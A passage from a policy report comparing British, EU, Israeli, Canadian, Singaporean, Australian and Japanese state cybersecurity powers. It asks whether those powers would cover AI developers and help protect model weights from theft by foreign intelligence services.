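| UK Bill, clause 43: directions | Covered only if another clause applies | Covered |
| NIS2: cloud and data centres | Unclear, for the same reason as clause 7 | Covered |
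| NIS2: research organisations | Possibly covered, through the Paris subsidiary | Not covered |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Covered | Not covered |

UK law therefore clearly covers the landlord but may not cover the developer at all. Smith argues that the developer could become a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. That is possible, but a regulator would have to decide that problems at the developer could disrupt an essential service and seriously affect the economy or society, so the developer would again be covered because of the risk of an outage.

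The cloud company's duties help protect the developer from some spies. If an intruder broke into the cloud company's control systems, the company would have to report it and warn affected customers, and the developer could start checking its weights. If the intruder instead signed in with a password stolen from one of the developer's engineers, the cloud company's computers would work as intended, so the company would probably have nothing to report and might never know. EU rules for cloud companies treat the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident only when the secrets belong to the cloud company.

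If the developer bought the building, a 20-megawatt data centre, it would fall under clause 4 and face deadlines, fines and possible directions, although its weights would be as valuable as before. Until then, the British government mostly asks of it what it asks of any other business. In April 2026 ministers urged every business to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a Cyber Essentials certificate and join Early Warning (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*).

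### The argument for designating AI developers

An argument for designating the developers themselves needs five premises:

1. Foreign states want what AI developers hold.
2. A theft could harm people who have no dealings with the developer.
3. Without a legal duty, developers will spend less on security than the public needs.
4. The state can write a rule that picks out the right companies.
5. Designation would make those companies harder to steal from.

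Good evidence, including a public warning from the NSA, shows that foreign states are interested in AI developers. How much a theft would harm outsiders depends on the model. Kendall and Jarvis reported that AISI found Anthropic's Mythos substantially better at cyber attacks than any model it had previously assessed. A foreign intelligence service with a copy could remove the restrictions and use it to attack anyone.

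The premise about spending is more debatable. Developers lose a great deal from a theft, and the largest are hiring their own counterintelligence teams. But a company that isolates its best model on a closed network slows its researchers while its rivals carry on. Commercial self-interest may be enough to make developers fund SL3, but it seems much less likely to make them fund SL5, where most of the extra benefit goes to the public.

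Writing the rule is difficult because thresholds go out of date quickly. Only a few models had used 10²⁵ calculations when EU legislators chose that number in 2023, and dozens had by 2025. Better methods also let developers get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. According to Kendall and Jarvis, AISI thought in April that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, while the Bill will have taken over a year to pass. The usual solution is to let officials revise the number, as the AI Act does, or to name companies individually. Both depend on officials who understand the technology, and the UK has more of them than most governments because of AISI.

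A public list also helps spies choose targets. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. This hardly matters for the best-known developers, since foreign intelligence services can identify them from news reports. But a public list could draw attention to a 20-person supplier that is unknown outside the industry and whose software every large developer uses. The state could notify such a company privately instead, although its customers could not then check that it met the standard.

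The weakest premise is that designation would make theft harder. A small developer's security engineers would probably also fill in the forms, and during an intrusion they would have to write a notice due within 24 hours while trying to find the intruder. To cut the paperwork, Lord Clement-Jones proposed that companies with a recognised certificate, such as Cyber Essentials Plus, would normally count as compliant. But Cyber Essentials Plus is nowhere near enough to stop a top-tier state, so the proposal would save work by accepting much weaker security.

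Regulation may also lead companies to delay or withhold models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Those figures do not isolate the effect of security rules, and a short delay may be worth accepting if it prevents a foreign intelligence service from obtaining model weights.

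The compliance objection is strongest against duties written for other industries. A rule that made developers keep backup generators and report outages would take up money and attention without hindering spies. The objection is weaker against requirements to encrypt weights, limit access to them and test the defences, because a careful developer would do that work anyway. Even these measures would fall short of the top of RAND's scale, which developers would probably need the state's help to reach. The EU has already imposed the duty on developers without offering that help.

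## Israel's National Cyber Directorate and its power to direct companies

Israeli officials can order some private companies to take particular steps against an attack in progress. The main agency, the Israel National Cyber Directorate (INCD), has a hotline and a response team that any company can use. Its power to direct companies rests largely on wartime legislation. A bill partway through parliament would make this power permanent and extend it to hundreds of organisations.

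### From Shin Bet to a civilian agency

In 2002 the government made Shin Bet responsible for supervising critical computer systems, such as those that run the electricity grid. Shin Bet had the technical skill and the intelligence about attackers, but it is also a secret service that investigates people, which made it an awkward adviser for ordinary businesses.

The government built a civilian alternative in stages. In 2011 it set up a National Cyber Bureau in the prime minister's office to make policy. In February 2015 it decided to create a separate authority to defend civilian networks, and made ministries responsible for cyber security in the industries they regulate. In 2016 parliament transferred responsibility for most critical infrastructure from Shin Bet to the new authority, though Shin Bet kept some operators, mainly in telecoms. A government decision in December 2017 led the bureau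 and the authority to merge into the INCD.

Government decisions can reorganise ministries, but they give officials little power over private firms. A 2018 draft law would have let INCD staff demand documents, enter premises and, in some circumstances, act on a company's computers. Critics said these powers were too broad, and the draft never became law.

Rivalry between agencies also caused delay. Gaby Portnoy, who led the INCD from 2022 to 2025, said that each security body had its own idea of how things should be, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). His choice to write a law for the whole country, with separate powers for each ministry, also made the negotiations harder.

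### Emergency powers over digital suppliers

After war began on 7 October 2023, the INCD gained some of the powers it had failed to get in peacetime. On 27 November the government issued emergency regulations for companies that provide digital or storage services, according to Gornitzky's *New Cyber Regulations Relating to the War in Gaza* (2023). Officials could instruct such a company to detect, prevent or contain a serious attack. The INCD, Shin Bet's cyber division and the Defence Ministry's head of security held this power for incidents that threatened national security or public safety, according to Ravia and Hammer's *Israeli Emergency Regulations on Severe Data Incidents* (2023). Parliament replaced the regulations with a temporary law before the end of the year.

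The government started with digital suppliers because an attack on one can spread to its customers, as the attack on the web-hosting firm Signature-IT did that month.

The government added more powers on 23 June 2025, during that month's war with Iran. Ministers approved them by voting in a WhatsApp group, according to CTech's *Israel expands cyber powers amid rising threats*. The new rules lasted one month. The Government of Israel's *תקנות שעת חירום (חרבות ברזל)* (2025) set out three main changes:

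- Officials could demand documents as soon as they had reasonable grounds to suspect a severe attack. They no longer had to establish first that the attack was severe.
- A supplier had to report an attack immediately if it might spread or seriously damage the supplier's service.
- Once officials had told the supplier that an attack was severe, it had to warn any connected organisation that the attack might directly harm.

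A supplier could avoid all three by declaring that it met certain recognised security standards and attaching the certificates. Shwartz Altshuler told CTech that this gave companies a reason to improve their security without coercion. But under this exemption a certified supplier that discovered a foreign spy did not have to report the intrusion.

### Who supervises whom

Several Israeli agencies now supervise companies, and a company's industry largely determines which one is responsible for it. Shwartz Altshuler describes Shin Bet as overseeing critical infrastructure but leaves out the INCD's share of that work.

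| Organisation | Who supervises its cyber security |
|---|---|
| Most operators of critical infrastructure | INCD |
| Some critical infrastructure, mainly telecoms | Shin Bet |
| Arms makers that the defence minister names | The Defence Ministry's security directorate |
| Most government ministries | The National Digital Agency |
| Banks and insurers | Financial regulators |
| Other companies in regulated industries, such as health and energy | A cyber unit in the relevant ministry, with professional guidance from the INCD |
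| Digital and hosting companies | INCD, with power to direct them during a severe attack |
| Most other businesses | Nobody |

The Defence Ministry's security directorate (Malmab, its Hebrew acronym) protects classified information both in the ministry and at arms makers, so it has more reason than the other supervisors to worry about quiet theft. Under the June 2025 rules, digital suppliers to these arms makers had to report attacks to Malmab instead of the INCD.

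The ministries' cyber units are a weak point. In the explanatory notes to its National Cyber Defence Bill, *הצעת חוק הגנת הסייבר הלאומית, התשפ"ו-2026* (2026), the Government of Israel acknowledges that over the past decade regulators have differed widely in the money, skill and tools they devoted to cyber defence. This has left some industries much better protected than others. The INCD could advise the units but not compel them. The State Comptroller, who audits the government, found that the INCD's guidance had largely remained "recommendations only", according to Ynetnews' *Government indifference, exposed databases*.

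### What an ordinary company gets

A company without a supervisor can still get help from the INCD's national computer emergency response team, which anyone can reach by dialling 119. The hotline received about 26,500 reports in 2025, 55% more than the year before. The rise could mean more attacks, better public awareness or both. Members of the public also call about suspicious messages, so the figure does not show how many companies were breached.

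Suppose the IT manager of a 300-person company calls the INCD's response team about a login from an unfamiliar country. The team can help judge how serious it is, explain how to contain it and compare it with attacks elsewhere. If the same intruder has appeared at other companies, the INCD can alert the rest of the industry. The manager can ignore the advice, and the company normally pays for the repairs.

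The INCD also publishes general warnings and works with security operations centres that watch for threats to particular industries. A hospital can hear from people who understand medical equipment, while a national centre looks for attacks that cross from one industry to another. A company outside the listed industries relies more on the hotline and the public warnings.

The INCD has the advantage of connecting companies with the security services. An intelligence agency that finds a company's name on a foreign hacker's target list can pass a warning through the INCD, a civilian body that already deals with businesses. This may reassure a company that would be nervous about a call from Shin Bet.

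### The National Cyber Defence Bill

The government published a draft of the bill in January 2026. *Israel Publishes Draft Bill on National Cyber Protection* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) describes it as the government's third attempt in recent years to put the system into law. A revised text followed on 27 May, and the bill passed its first reading on 8 June with no votes against, according to The Jerusalem Post's *National Cyber Defense Bill passes first reading during war with Iran*. It then went to the Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee to be prepared for its second and third readings.

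Parliament seems not to have voted on the bill again by early December. Israel held elections in the autumn, and The Jerusalem Post had predicted in the spring that the law would not be complete before 2027. Because the bill has passed its first reading, Israeli rules allow the new parliament to continue with it instead of starting again.

The bill requires every organisation to take reasonable security measures. Whether a measure is reasonable depends on the organisation's size, the risk, the cost and what similar organisations do. The government says this duty clarifies existing law, and the bill sets no specific penalty for breaching the duty.

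The stricter duties apply to "essential organisations", which include government bodies and companies in ten sectors: communications, energy, water, health, hazardous chemicals, transport, local government, food and essential supplies, digital and storage services, and agriculture. Each sector has its own test, such as 200,000 subscribers for a communications provider or more than 100 megawatts of capacity for an electricity producer. In January the Jerusalem Post put the likely total at 400 to 600 organisations.

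The minister responsible for a sector could also designate a company that does not meet its threshold, but only in exceptional circumstances. The company could argue against designation, and the minister would have to consult a committee that includes the INCD, Shin Bet and the finance and defence ministries. A company designated this way would have a year to reach the required level of security.

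The bill's basic level covers the familiar parts of a security programme, including risk analysis, access control, encryption, supplier checks, secure software development, staff training and plans for recovering from an attack. An organisation could choose one of several recognised standards and apply the parts that match the bill's requirements. If it was unsure whether it complied, it could ask its supervisor for an opinion, normally given within 60 days. Relying on standards that many companies already use keeps costs down, but it also means the basic level is far below what a developer would need against a top-tier state.

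#### Reporting an attack

An essential organisation would have to report an attack that might significantly disrupt its service, spread to others, or damage or expose a "significant information asset". Such an asset is information whose compromise could seriously harm national security or public safety.

The INCD originally wanted these organisations to report immediately, because attacks on Israel had become so frequent. The May text gives them a choice:

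- They can report immediately and send a final report soon after they have dealt with the attack.
- They can send a first report within 24 hours, an update within 72 hours and a final report about a month later, with further updates if officials ask.

The second option resembles the European rules. The first requires a faster call but less paperwork, which may suit a small security team better. Under either option, one report would reach both the INCD and the sector's supervisor.

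#### Penalties

Most violations would carry a penalty of NIS 640,000 (roughly $200,000), doubled for a repeat offence, according to Gornitzky's *National Cyber Defense Bill* (2026). Executives who failed to supervise compliance could also face personal fines. The January draft allowed up to two years in prison for crimes such as refusing to follow emergency instructions.

The fine is small for a large company and far below the maximums in the British Bill. An Israeli executive might worry more about personal liability than about the fine.

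An organisation that meets stricter standards and submits a sworn statement would be exempt from some of the duties. If the exemption again covered reporting, as it did in June 2025, the INCD could lose information from some of the companies that most attract skilled spies.

### How officials would give a direction

The bill contains two kinds of direction. With the prime minister's approval, the head of the INCD could issue an urgent direction before any attack if a weakness might allow severe attacks on several essential organisations. An organisation could object within 48 hours, arguing that the risk did not apply to it or that another measure would work, but it would normally have to comply while it waited for an answer.

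Directions during an attack follow a longer procedure. Suppose that an intruder is inside a water company with 600,000 customers, and the company has done little about it:

1. A senior official at the sector's supervisor decides that the attack is severe and that the state needs to get involved, after consulting the INCD if there is time.
2. Another official tells the company why. The official can leave out anything that would expose intelligence sources or methods.
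3. The company gets a reasonable period to find and stop the intruder itself, and reports on what it has done.
4. If its response is inadequate, the official announces an intention to give orders and hears the company's objections.
5. The official can then order the company to scan its computers, remove malicious files, install a type of security software, disconnect a machine or hand over copies of relevant data. The official must consider privacy, cost and disruption, and choose the least harmful measure that would work.
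6. The company carries out the order by a deadline and reports back.

The INCD could take over this procedure if the supervisor asked for help, or if the attack might spread quickly, cross into another sector or threaten national security. It could also give directions to digital and storage companies that did not count as essential. The army's head of cyber defence could declare an attack severe if it threatened military operations, and Shin Bet would have its own power to declare one severe.

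A company that deals competently with an attack should never reach step 5. The government's notes to the May text say explicitly that the company carries out the orders and that the official may not act on its computers, although Gornitzky's summary mentions the authorities "executing cyber defense actions on computer data" and the Jerusalem Post expected the law to cover rapid response teams and remote access to hacked organisations. That restriction is a significant retreat from the powers in the 2018 draft.

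The company would presumably pay for the work, since its own staff or contractors would do it. Obeying an order to disconnect a server could cost the company far more in lost business than the fine for refusing, which is one reason officials have to consider any cost estimate it provides.

### Chachko's criticism and the INCD's case for speed

The legal scholar Elena Chachko argued in *Persistent Aggrandizement?* (2020) that the Israeli design invites the state to monitor civilian networks and co-opts private companies into national defence. Part of her criticism concerns powers that the latest bill no longer contains.

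Monitoring raises concern because an agency needs data from many networks to detect attacks early, so it has a reason to seek access to any network it cannot see. The records that reveal an intruder may also reveal which employee wrote to a journalist or looked for another job. The INCD is a civilian agency, but it works closely with Shin Bet, which could find such records useful for other purposes.

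Companies become part of the state's defence because they own the networks and hold the data. The bill could require a hosting company to search its own systems, copy files for an official and warn its customers. Those customers may not have expected their supplier to carry out government orders.

To address these worries, the bill would require officials to record every direction in writing and let them use personal data only for cyber defence. They would normally have to delete that data within two years. Under the January draft, the INCD would also report to the attorney-general and parliament's Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee at least once a year on attacks and the information it had received.

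These safeguards depend heavily on the INCD's own conduct. A company that objected to an urgent direction would take its objection to a senior manager at the INCD, which had issued the direction. It could challenge the direction in court, like other government decisions, but a judge might not rule until after the company had disconnected its servers.

The INCD also has a poor record on reporting. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel audit flags cyber gaps, urges national action to strengthen security* reported that between 2020 and June 2025 the agency failed to submit the half-yearly reports it owed to the prime minister, the head of Shin Bet and the chair of the same parliamentary committee, among others. Those reports covered how well Israel's computer systems were protected, not the use of powers over companies, but an annual report to parliament is still a weak safeguard if the agency can miss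 such deadlines for five years.

The INCD's main argument for its powers is speed. Yossi Karadi, its head, said in January that the law would let it block and contain attacks much more quickly. He also wants the INCD to know in advance what defences and weaknesses companies have, so that its staff do not have to find out during an attack. If malware designed to delete files is spreading through a hosting company, hundreds of customers could lose their data because of a delay of a few hours.

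Some businesses reject this reasoning and call the proposal "draconian". Shwartz Altshuler replies that the proposal would not let the state manage companies' systems, and compares it to Israel's building standards for bomb shelters. The comparison works for a supplier whose failure would harm its customers, but is less persuasive for a company that holds sensitive data and whose failure would disrupt nobody else, because an order to copy files might create more risk than it removed.

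Speed also matters less against a patient spy. An intruder who has been reading a company's email for eight months will not do much more harm in the next three hours. If the company disconnects one server in a hurry, the spy may notice, delete the evidence and return through another route. To help keep an investigation secret, officials could delay the warning to other organisations. But the rest of the procedure is designed for cases where everyone wants to stop the attack as soon as possible.

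### Disruption by Iran or quiet theft

Israel built most of this arrangement to keep services running. The bill's tests count subscribers, megawatts and water customers, which measure how many people an outage would hurt. In November, Karadi said the biggest threat was an attacker damaging critical infrastructure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces thousands of cyberattacks as Iran turns to AI*. This focus is understandable in a country at war with Iran, whose hackers have tried to delete companies' data and break into security cameras.

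In 2025 attackers tried to disrupt a hospital near Tel Aviv on Yom Kippur, and others deleted the servers of a cloud company's clients. Victims notice such attacks at once, and the INCD's hotline, rapid reporting and sector centres work best when a victim knows something is wrong.

But the threat has also included espionage. The Israeli State Comptroller's *היערכות המדינה לאירועי סייבר ותפקודה במהלך מלחמת חרבות ברזל* (2026) describes wartime attacks that aimed to collect intelligence as well as cause harm. Attackers first concentrated on influence operations and blocking access to services, then moved towards deleting data and, in 2024, towards collecting information on civilians and other targets. According to Ynetnews, they also recruited collaborators and spies through social media.

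The May text would require an essential organisation to report unauthorised access to a significant information asset, even if the intruder only copied it and the service never stopped. Officials could also treat the intrusion as severe and give the organisation directions. This is better than a law that covers only outages, but the company still has to discover the theft.

The definition also leaves out most trade secrets. The theft of a drug formula might ruin the company that developed it without seriously harming national security or public safety. The INCD's remit does not include the non-digital routes that the NPSA covers in the UK, such as a questionable investor or a visitor with a recording device. Shin Bet investigates foreign spies, but it supervises companies' computers in only part of the critical infrastructure.

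The evidence of success also concerns disruption. The comptroller found that no cyber incident had significantly harmed the economy between the start of the war and June 2025, although hundreds could have caused significant damage. The INCD says its work with its partners prevented the enemy from achieving anything significant. It probably deserves some credit, but nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded without it. The government also says that the temporary law greatly improved the country's cyber defence, but it made this claim while arguing for a permanent version.

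None of this shows whether foreign states have stolen companies' secrets. A successful theft would not cut off power or close hospitals, so it would not count against the INCD's record.

### Whether an AI developer would fall under it

A 300-person AI developer in Tel Aviv that sells access to its model online can already call 119. Under the bill, it would have the general duty to take reasonable measures, but no official could fine it for failing to do so.

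An AI developer's product might also make it a digital service provider. The bill's definition covers software services, including online software, if the provider's computers connect or send data to the customers' computers. It exempts online software from companies with an annual turnover in Israel of NIS 5 million or less. For an Israeli developer with mostly foreign customers, the exemption might therefore depend on whether officials count exports as turnover in Israel.

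If the developer qualified, the INCD could direct it during a severe attack even if it was not an essential organisation. The temporary law already gives the INCD a similar power over digital suppliers. The developer would be classed as essential, and so face compulsory standards and reporting, only if it also met the test for its sector. In January that test was at least 50 employees or a turnover of NIS 40 million, with a separate route for companies that served the government, according to Barnea Jaffa Lande's *Israel Publishes National Cybersecurity Draft Bill*. A 300-person developer would have passed. The government has since described its sector tests as deliberately narrower than the European ones, so the final threshold could be higher.

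Officials would then have to decide whether the model weights were a significant information asset. The case would be strong for a model that could help a hostile state carry out cyber attacks, because its theft could harm national security, and weaker for a model that wrote advertising copy, however much it cost to train. The INCD plans to publish examples of attacks that organisations must report, and could settle much of this uncertainty by including the theft of weights.

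A second developer, with 30 staff, only does research. It has not released a product and provides no service to anyone, so it would probably fall outside the digital sector. NIS2 includes research as a separate sector, but the government chose not to because it wanted to start with services at the core of the economy. A minister can make an exception only for a company in a listed sector. The INCD could therefore advise this developer but not direct it, even if its unreleased weights were the most valuable in the country.

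The small developer might get stricter supervision by working for the armed forces. The bill lets the defence minister designate companies as essential to the defence establishment, and gives Malmab's head the power to issue them urgent directions. That would put the developer under officials used to protecting secrets from foreign intelligence services. But Malmab would supervise it because the military needs its work, so a developer with equally dangerous weights and no defence contract might never come to Malmab's attention.

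## State operators working inside private networks

In an intervention, state operators work directly on a company's systems. In Canada they need the owner's request, while Australian law lets them act without the owner's consent as a last resort. Under Israel's bill, an official could order a company to disconnect a server, but the company's own staff would have to do it. Japan's police and armed forces can break into the attacker's machines, which serves the same purpose, though it is not strictly intervention because nobody touches the victim's network.

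The hardest place for an AI developer to let outsiders work is its training cluster, the thousands of linked chips on which it trains a model. Suppose a 300-person developer is halfway through training on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the cluster costs $480,000 a day. Every few hours, the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished weights, to the cluster's storage. On a Friday evening, a security engineer finds an unknown program on a server that controls the cluster.

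### Canada's written request

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) is Canada's signals intelligence agency. The Parliament of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) lets it work on a private network after five steps:

1. The minister responsible for CSE designates the system, or the class it belongs to, as important to the government. An order from August 2020 covers organisations in sectors such as health, energy and telecoms.
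2. The owner or operator asks CSE for help in writing.
3. The head of CSE applies to the minister, setting out what its staff want to do.
4. The minister may authorise the work if it is reasonable and proportionate, among other conditions.
5. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, reviews the minister's decision. The authorisation has no effect until the commissioner approves it.

This is a lot of procedure for a company that wants the help, but the work can also affect other people. The Intelligence Commissioner (2024) explained that CSE may have to break Canadian laws to do this work, and may pick up private communications by accident. The Act gives authorised staff a legal justification for acts that would otherwise be offences. According to the Commissioner, the minister can let CSE acquire any information stored on or passing through the system, if the purpose is to help protect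 it. On a training cluster, that information could include the model weights.

The developer decides whether to invite CSE, but an invitation sent on Friday evening may be too late, so the arrangement looks more useful if the developer sets it up in advance. An authorisation can last up to a year. The Communications Security Establishment's 2017 outline, *Proposed Authorities & Capabilities for CSE*, described putting the agency's own security tools on private systems at the owner's request. A tool that was already running might have detected the unknown program before the engineer did.

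CSE has used this power. In 2025 the Intelligence Commissioner approved an authorisation to protect private and other non-federal systems. The decision describes CSE's work as defence against criminals and foreign states. Published decisions are partly redacted and concern whether the work is lawful, so they do not show how many intruders CSE has found. It is unclear whether the 2020 order covers AI developers. If it does not, the minister could designate them by another order, without a new law.

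### Singapore's operation against UNC3886

Singapore provides the best public account of state operators working alongside a company's staff. UNC3886, a group that the security firm Mandiant links to China, targeted all four of the country's major telecoms operators: M1, SIMBA Telecom, Singtel and StarHub. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026) describes the response, Operation Cyber Guardian. It lasted more than eleven months and involved over 100 defenders from six agencies, including the armed forces' digital service and the domestic security service.

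The telecoms companies detected the intruders first and told the authorities. In one case, the group used a flaw unknown to the software's maker to get past a firewall. In another, it hid itself with rootkits, programs that conceal other malware and keep an intruder's access open. Agency staff hunted for intruders, did forensic work and strengthened systems, according to Ong, of the Cyber Security Agency (CSA). They and the companies eventually closed the group's access points and expanded monitoring.

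The intruders took a small amount of technical data, which the CSA believes was mostly about the networks and would have helped them go further. They once gained limited access to critical systems, but not enough to disrupt services. The CSA found no evidence that they had reached customer records or other sensitive data.

This is a good result against a skilled group, though the CSA led the operation and was reporting on its own work. Rootkits also hide the traces investigators look for, so a lack of evidence is less reassuring here than it would be after a clumsy attack. The operation does show that a state can be patient. The government named the group in July 2025 but withheld details until February 2026 to avoid revealing what the defenders were doing.

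### Australia's powers without consent

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) does a similar job to GCHQ and CSE. Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* allows it to enter a company's systems even if the company objects.

The government first tries to resolve the incident with the company's cooperation, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Government Assistance in practice*. If that fails, the department's top official, the Secretary, applies to the Minister for Home Affairs. The minister has to make the decision personally, and normally must be satisfied of three things:

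- An incident has affected a critical infrastructure asset, is affecting one or is likely to.
- There is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security.
- No existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

A spy who copies files without disrupting anything could still meet the Act's first test, because an effect on the confidentiality of stored information counts. The minister can then authorise any of three powers.

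| Power | What it does | Further conditions | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-gathering direction | Makes the company hand over information that would help officials decide what to do | The demand is proportionate and technically feasible | Civil penalty |
| Action direction | Makes the company take or stop a particular measure | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, and the order is necessary, proportionate and feasible | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |
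| Intervention request | Sends ASD into the company's systems | The incident is a cyber incident, an action direction would not be effective, the company is unwilling or unable to respond properly, and the prime minister and defence minister agree | ASD staff can enter business premises anyway, and police can use reasonable force against property |

All three powers originally covered only cyber incidents. Amendments described in the Parliament of Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment* extended the directions to every kind of serious incident but left ASD's intervention power limited to cyber incidents.

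Once inside the network, ASD can install software, copy, change or delete data, and disconnect or remove computers. It cannot attack the intruder in return. The minister must show the company a draft of the authorisation and give it 24 hours to comment, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. Each authorisation lasts up to 20 days, after which the minister can issue another. An operation as long as Singapore's would need about 17 consecutive authorisations.

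#### Liability and review

A company that obeys a direction in good faith is not liable for damages, and neither are its staff, its contractors or other companies in its group. If a direction requires a cloud company to shut down a customer's servers, the customer therefore cannot recover its losses from the cloud company. ASD's staff and the police are immune from civil and criminal proceedings over how they use the intervention power. The Act provides compensation when the state acquires property, which covers far less than all the losses an intervention can cause.

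The company has limited ways to challenge a decision. The law firm Lander & Rogers notes that the usual statute for reviewing official decisions does not apply to these powers. The company could still go to the High Court under the constitution, but 20 days is a short time for a constitutional case.

#### Recorded use

The Secretary must report to a parliamentary committee on intelligence and security after using any of these powers in a cyber incident. The committee received no such reports in 2024–25, according to the Parliament of Australia's *D. Notifications and other reports provided to the Committee*. Companies may cooperate partly because they know the government could force them to, but a year without reports cannot show whether this happens.

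A milder power has also gone unused. The Secretary can require the operator of a "system of national significance", a category for the most important assets, to install software that sends technical data to ASD. In July 2026 the Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) proposed repealing this power and its related reporting requirements because they were difficult to operate. Canada's approach gives an agency a similar view of private networks, but only where the owners want it.

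### Industry's objections and the government's replies

In 2021, Microsoft told the parliamentary committee examining the Australian powers that a company was better placed than the government to respond to an attack on its own network. It warned that officials who gave orders without fully understanding the technology could make matters worse. The government agreed that industry would handle the vast majority of incidents, but said it was ultimately responsible for protecting the national interest. It described intervention as a last resort.

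Microsoft's argument is persuasive for Microsoft, which has far more security staff than most governments could send, but weaker for a 300-person company that has never faced a foreign intelligence service. The Act partly allows for both cases, because ASD can enter only if the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps. However, the minister decides whether that condition is met, on an application from the department that wants to intervene.

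Companies raised oversight again in Slay's (2026) *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, which received 50 written submissions. Some submitters wanted each use of the powers to be reviewed afterwards, and one wanted better safeguards for companies that an intervention affects indirectly, such as a cloud provider's customers. Slay summarised the general view as support for more oversight and transparency. But she also recommended that the government examine earlier powers to intervene.

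According to the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *Government Assistance*, an independent watchdog, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, already oversees ASD's actions, and Parliament receives annual statistics on the powers. ASD's head must also report to ministers within three months on what ASD did and how well it worked, but the Act does not require anyone to give the company a copy. A company that thought ASD had broken something would probably learn more from the kind of joint review the submissions requested.

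### Japan's operations against attackers' servers

Japan passed two laws on 16 May 2025, the Cyber Response Capabilities Enhancement Act and an act amending related laws (Onodera, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). The "active cyber defence" in these laws has little in common with the UK's free services of almost the same name. *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* describes four parts of the Japanese approach: closer cooperation with companies, monitoring of communications data, action against the source of an attack, and stronger government institutions.

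When officials see signs of a serious attack, Japan's police and Self-Defense Forces can enter the server behind it and delete the harmful programs. In March 2026 the cabinet set 1 October as the start date for these operations, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026). The government has longer to prepare to monitor communications. In *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expected monitoring within two and a half years of the law, or by about the end of 2027.

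The new Cyber Communications Oversight Committee supervises both activities. With its approval, the government can obtain data from telecoms companies without their consent, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025). The committee must also normally approve an operation against a server in advance, but in an emergency officials can act first and notify it afterwards. Critics fear that the monitoring will violate the secrecy of communications, which Japan's constitution guarantees.

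This approach would not interrupt the training run or require officials to have access to the weights. If the unknown program took its instructions from a server that the police could reach, they might cut the connection over the weekend. But the intruder could switch to another server, and the program would still be on the cluster. Someone would have to find it, remove it and work out what it had copied. If the intruder had already copied the weights to a computer with no internet connection, the police could not delete them.

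Attackers also often work through machines they have taken over from innocent owners. An operation might therefore disrupt a small company in another country that did not know its server was involved, and that company might reasonably ask Japan to pay for the damage. Before acting, officials have to judge who owns the server and how the owner's government will respond, which takes time.

A theft of weights might not trigger the power. The laws are aimed at attacks that could cause serious harm, mainly to essential services. A quiet theft from a developer would probably have to look like a threat to national security before the armed forces became involved.

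### Whether outsiders could defend a training cluster in time

*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* (Teo, 2026) describes how state teams in Singapore had to study the telecoms networks before they could hunt for threats in them. One of the team leaders came from the telecoms regulator, so the government already employed people who knew the industry. Few governments employ anyone who has run a cluster of 10,000 AI chips. These clusters use specialised networks and software, which the developer has often modified, and an outside team may struggle to tell an intruder's program from an engineer's unfinished experiment.

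Over a 10-gigabit connection, a thief can copy a one-terabyte set of weights out of the building in about 13 minutes. No state team will arrive that quickly, and under the Australian procedure the company's period for comments alone could be a hundred times longer. If the developer physically limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the same theft would take more than eleven days. The cap on outgoing data in the draft SL5 standard would therefore slow the thief and could give outsiders time to help.

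State operators could still help after a theft. They may recognise the intruder's tools from other cases and know where the group that uses them usually hides a second way in. They could learn the layout of the developer's computing cluster beforehand by rehearsing with its engineers, and a voluntary scheme like Canada's would make this easy to arrange. The Australian Signals Directorate could also rehearse with a willing company, but cooperation has probably broken down by the time the Australian minister uses the power to intervene.

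An Australian developer's cluster may not qualify anyway. The current rules for data centres depend heavily on whose data a company handles, and the Department of Home Affairs wants to replace them with tests based on the facility or service. It proposes covering shared data centres above one megawatt but leaving out systems that a company uses solely for its own purposes. A rented cluster would probably be in a covered building, but the rules might not cover an identical one that the developer owned and used only for its own research. The minister could still apply the rules to that cluster by privately declaring it critical.

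### Who pays for damage and lost time

Investigators often want to stop a machine and copy its contents before anything changes. If they stopped the whole cluster for three days, the developer would lose $1.44 million of computing time and might fall behind its rivals. They might also delete an infected file that was the only copy of a recent change to the training code.

Under a voluntary arrangement, before the developer requests help, it can agree with the agency which machines may be stopped, who must approve a deletion and who pays if something breaks. It would need these terms in writing, because the Canadian rule that protects CSE's staff from prosecution would not cover them.

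In Australia the developer would probably bear the loss. ASD's immunity rules out an ordinary claim against its staff, and leaving chips idle does not appear to count as the state acquiring property. The developer might have a better case if ASD took servers away and kept them. Immunity makes it easier for operators to act quickly while an attack is spreading, because they need not worry about a lawsuit. But it also leaves the loss from a mistake with the company, which had the least say in the decision.

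### A new path to the weights

Anyone who can search a cluster for an intruder may also be able to reach what the intruder wants. State operators need accounts, monitoring software and sometimes their own equipment on the network. A foreign intelligence service that had recruited one of those operators, or broken into their agency's tools, could use that access to get past the developer's defences.

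Another risk is that an investigator who copies a storage server also copies the checkpoints on it, leaving the weights in a government laboratory that the developer does not control. Australia's Act requires ASD to remove any device it connected and return any it took, but that provision does not cover software ASD installed or data it copied.

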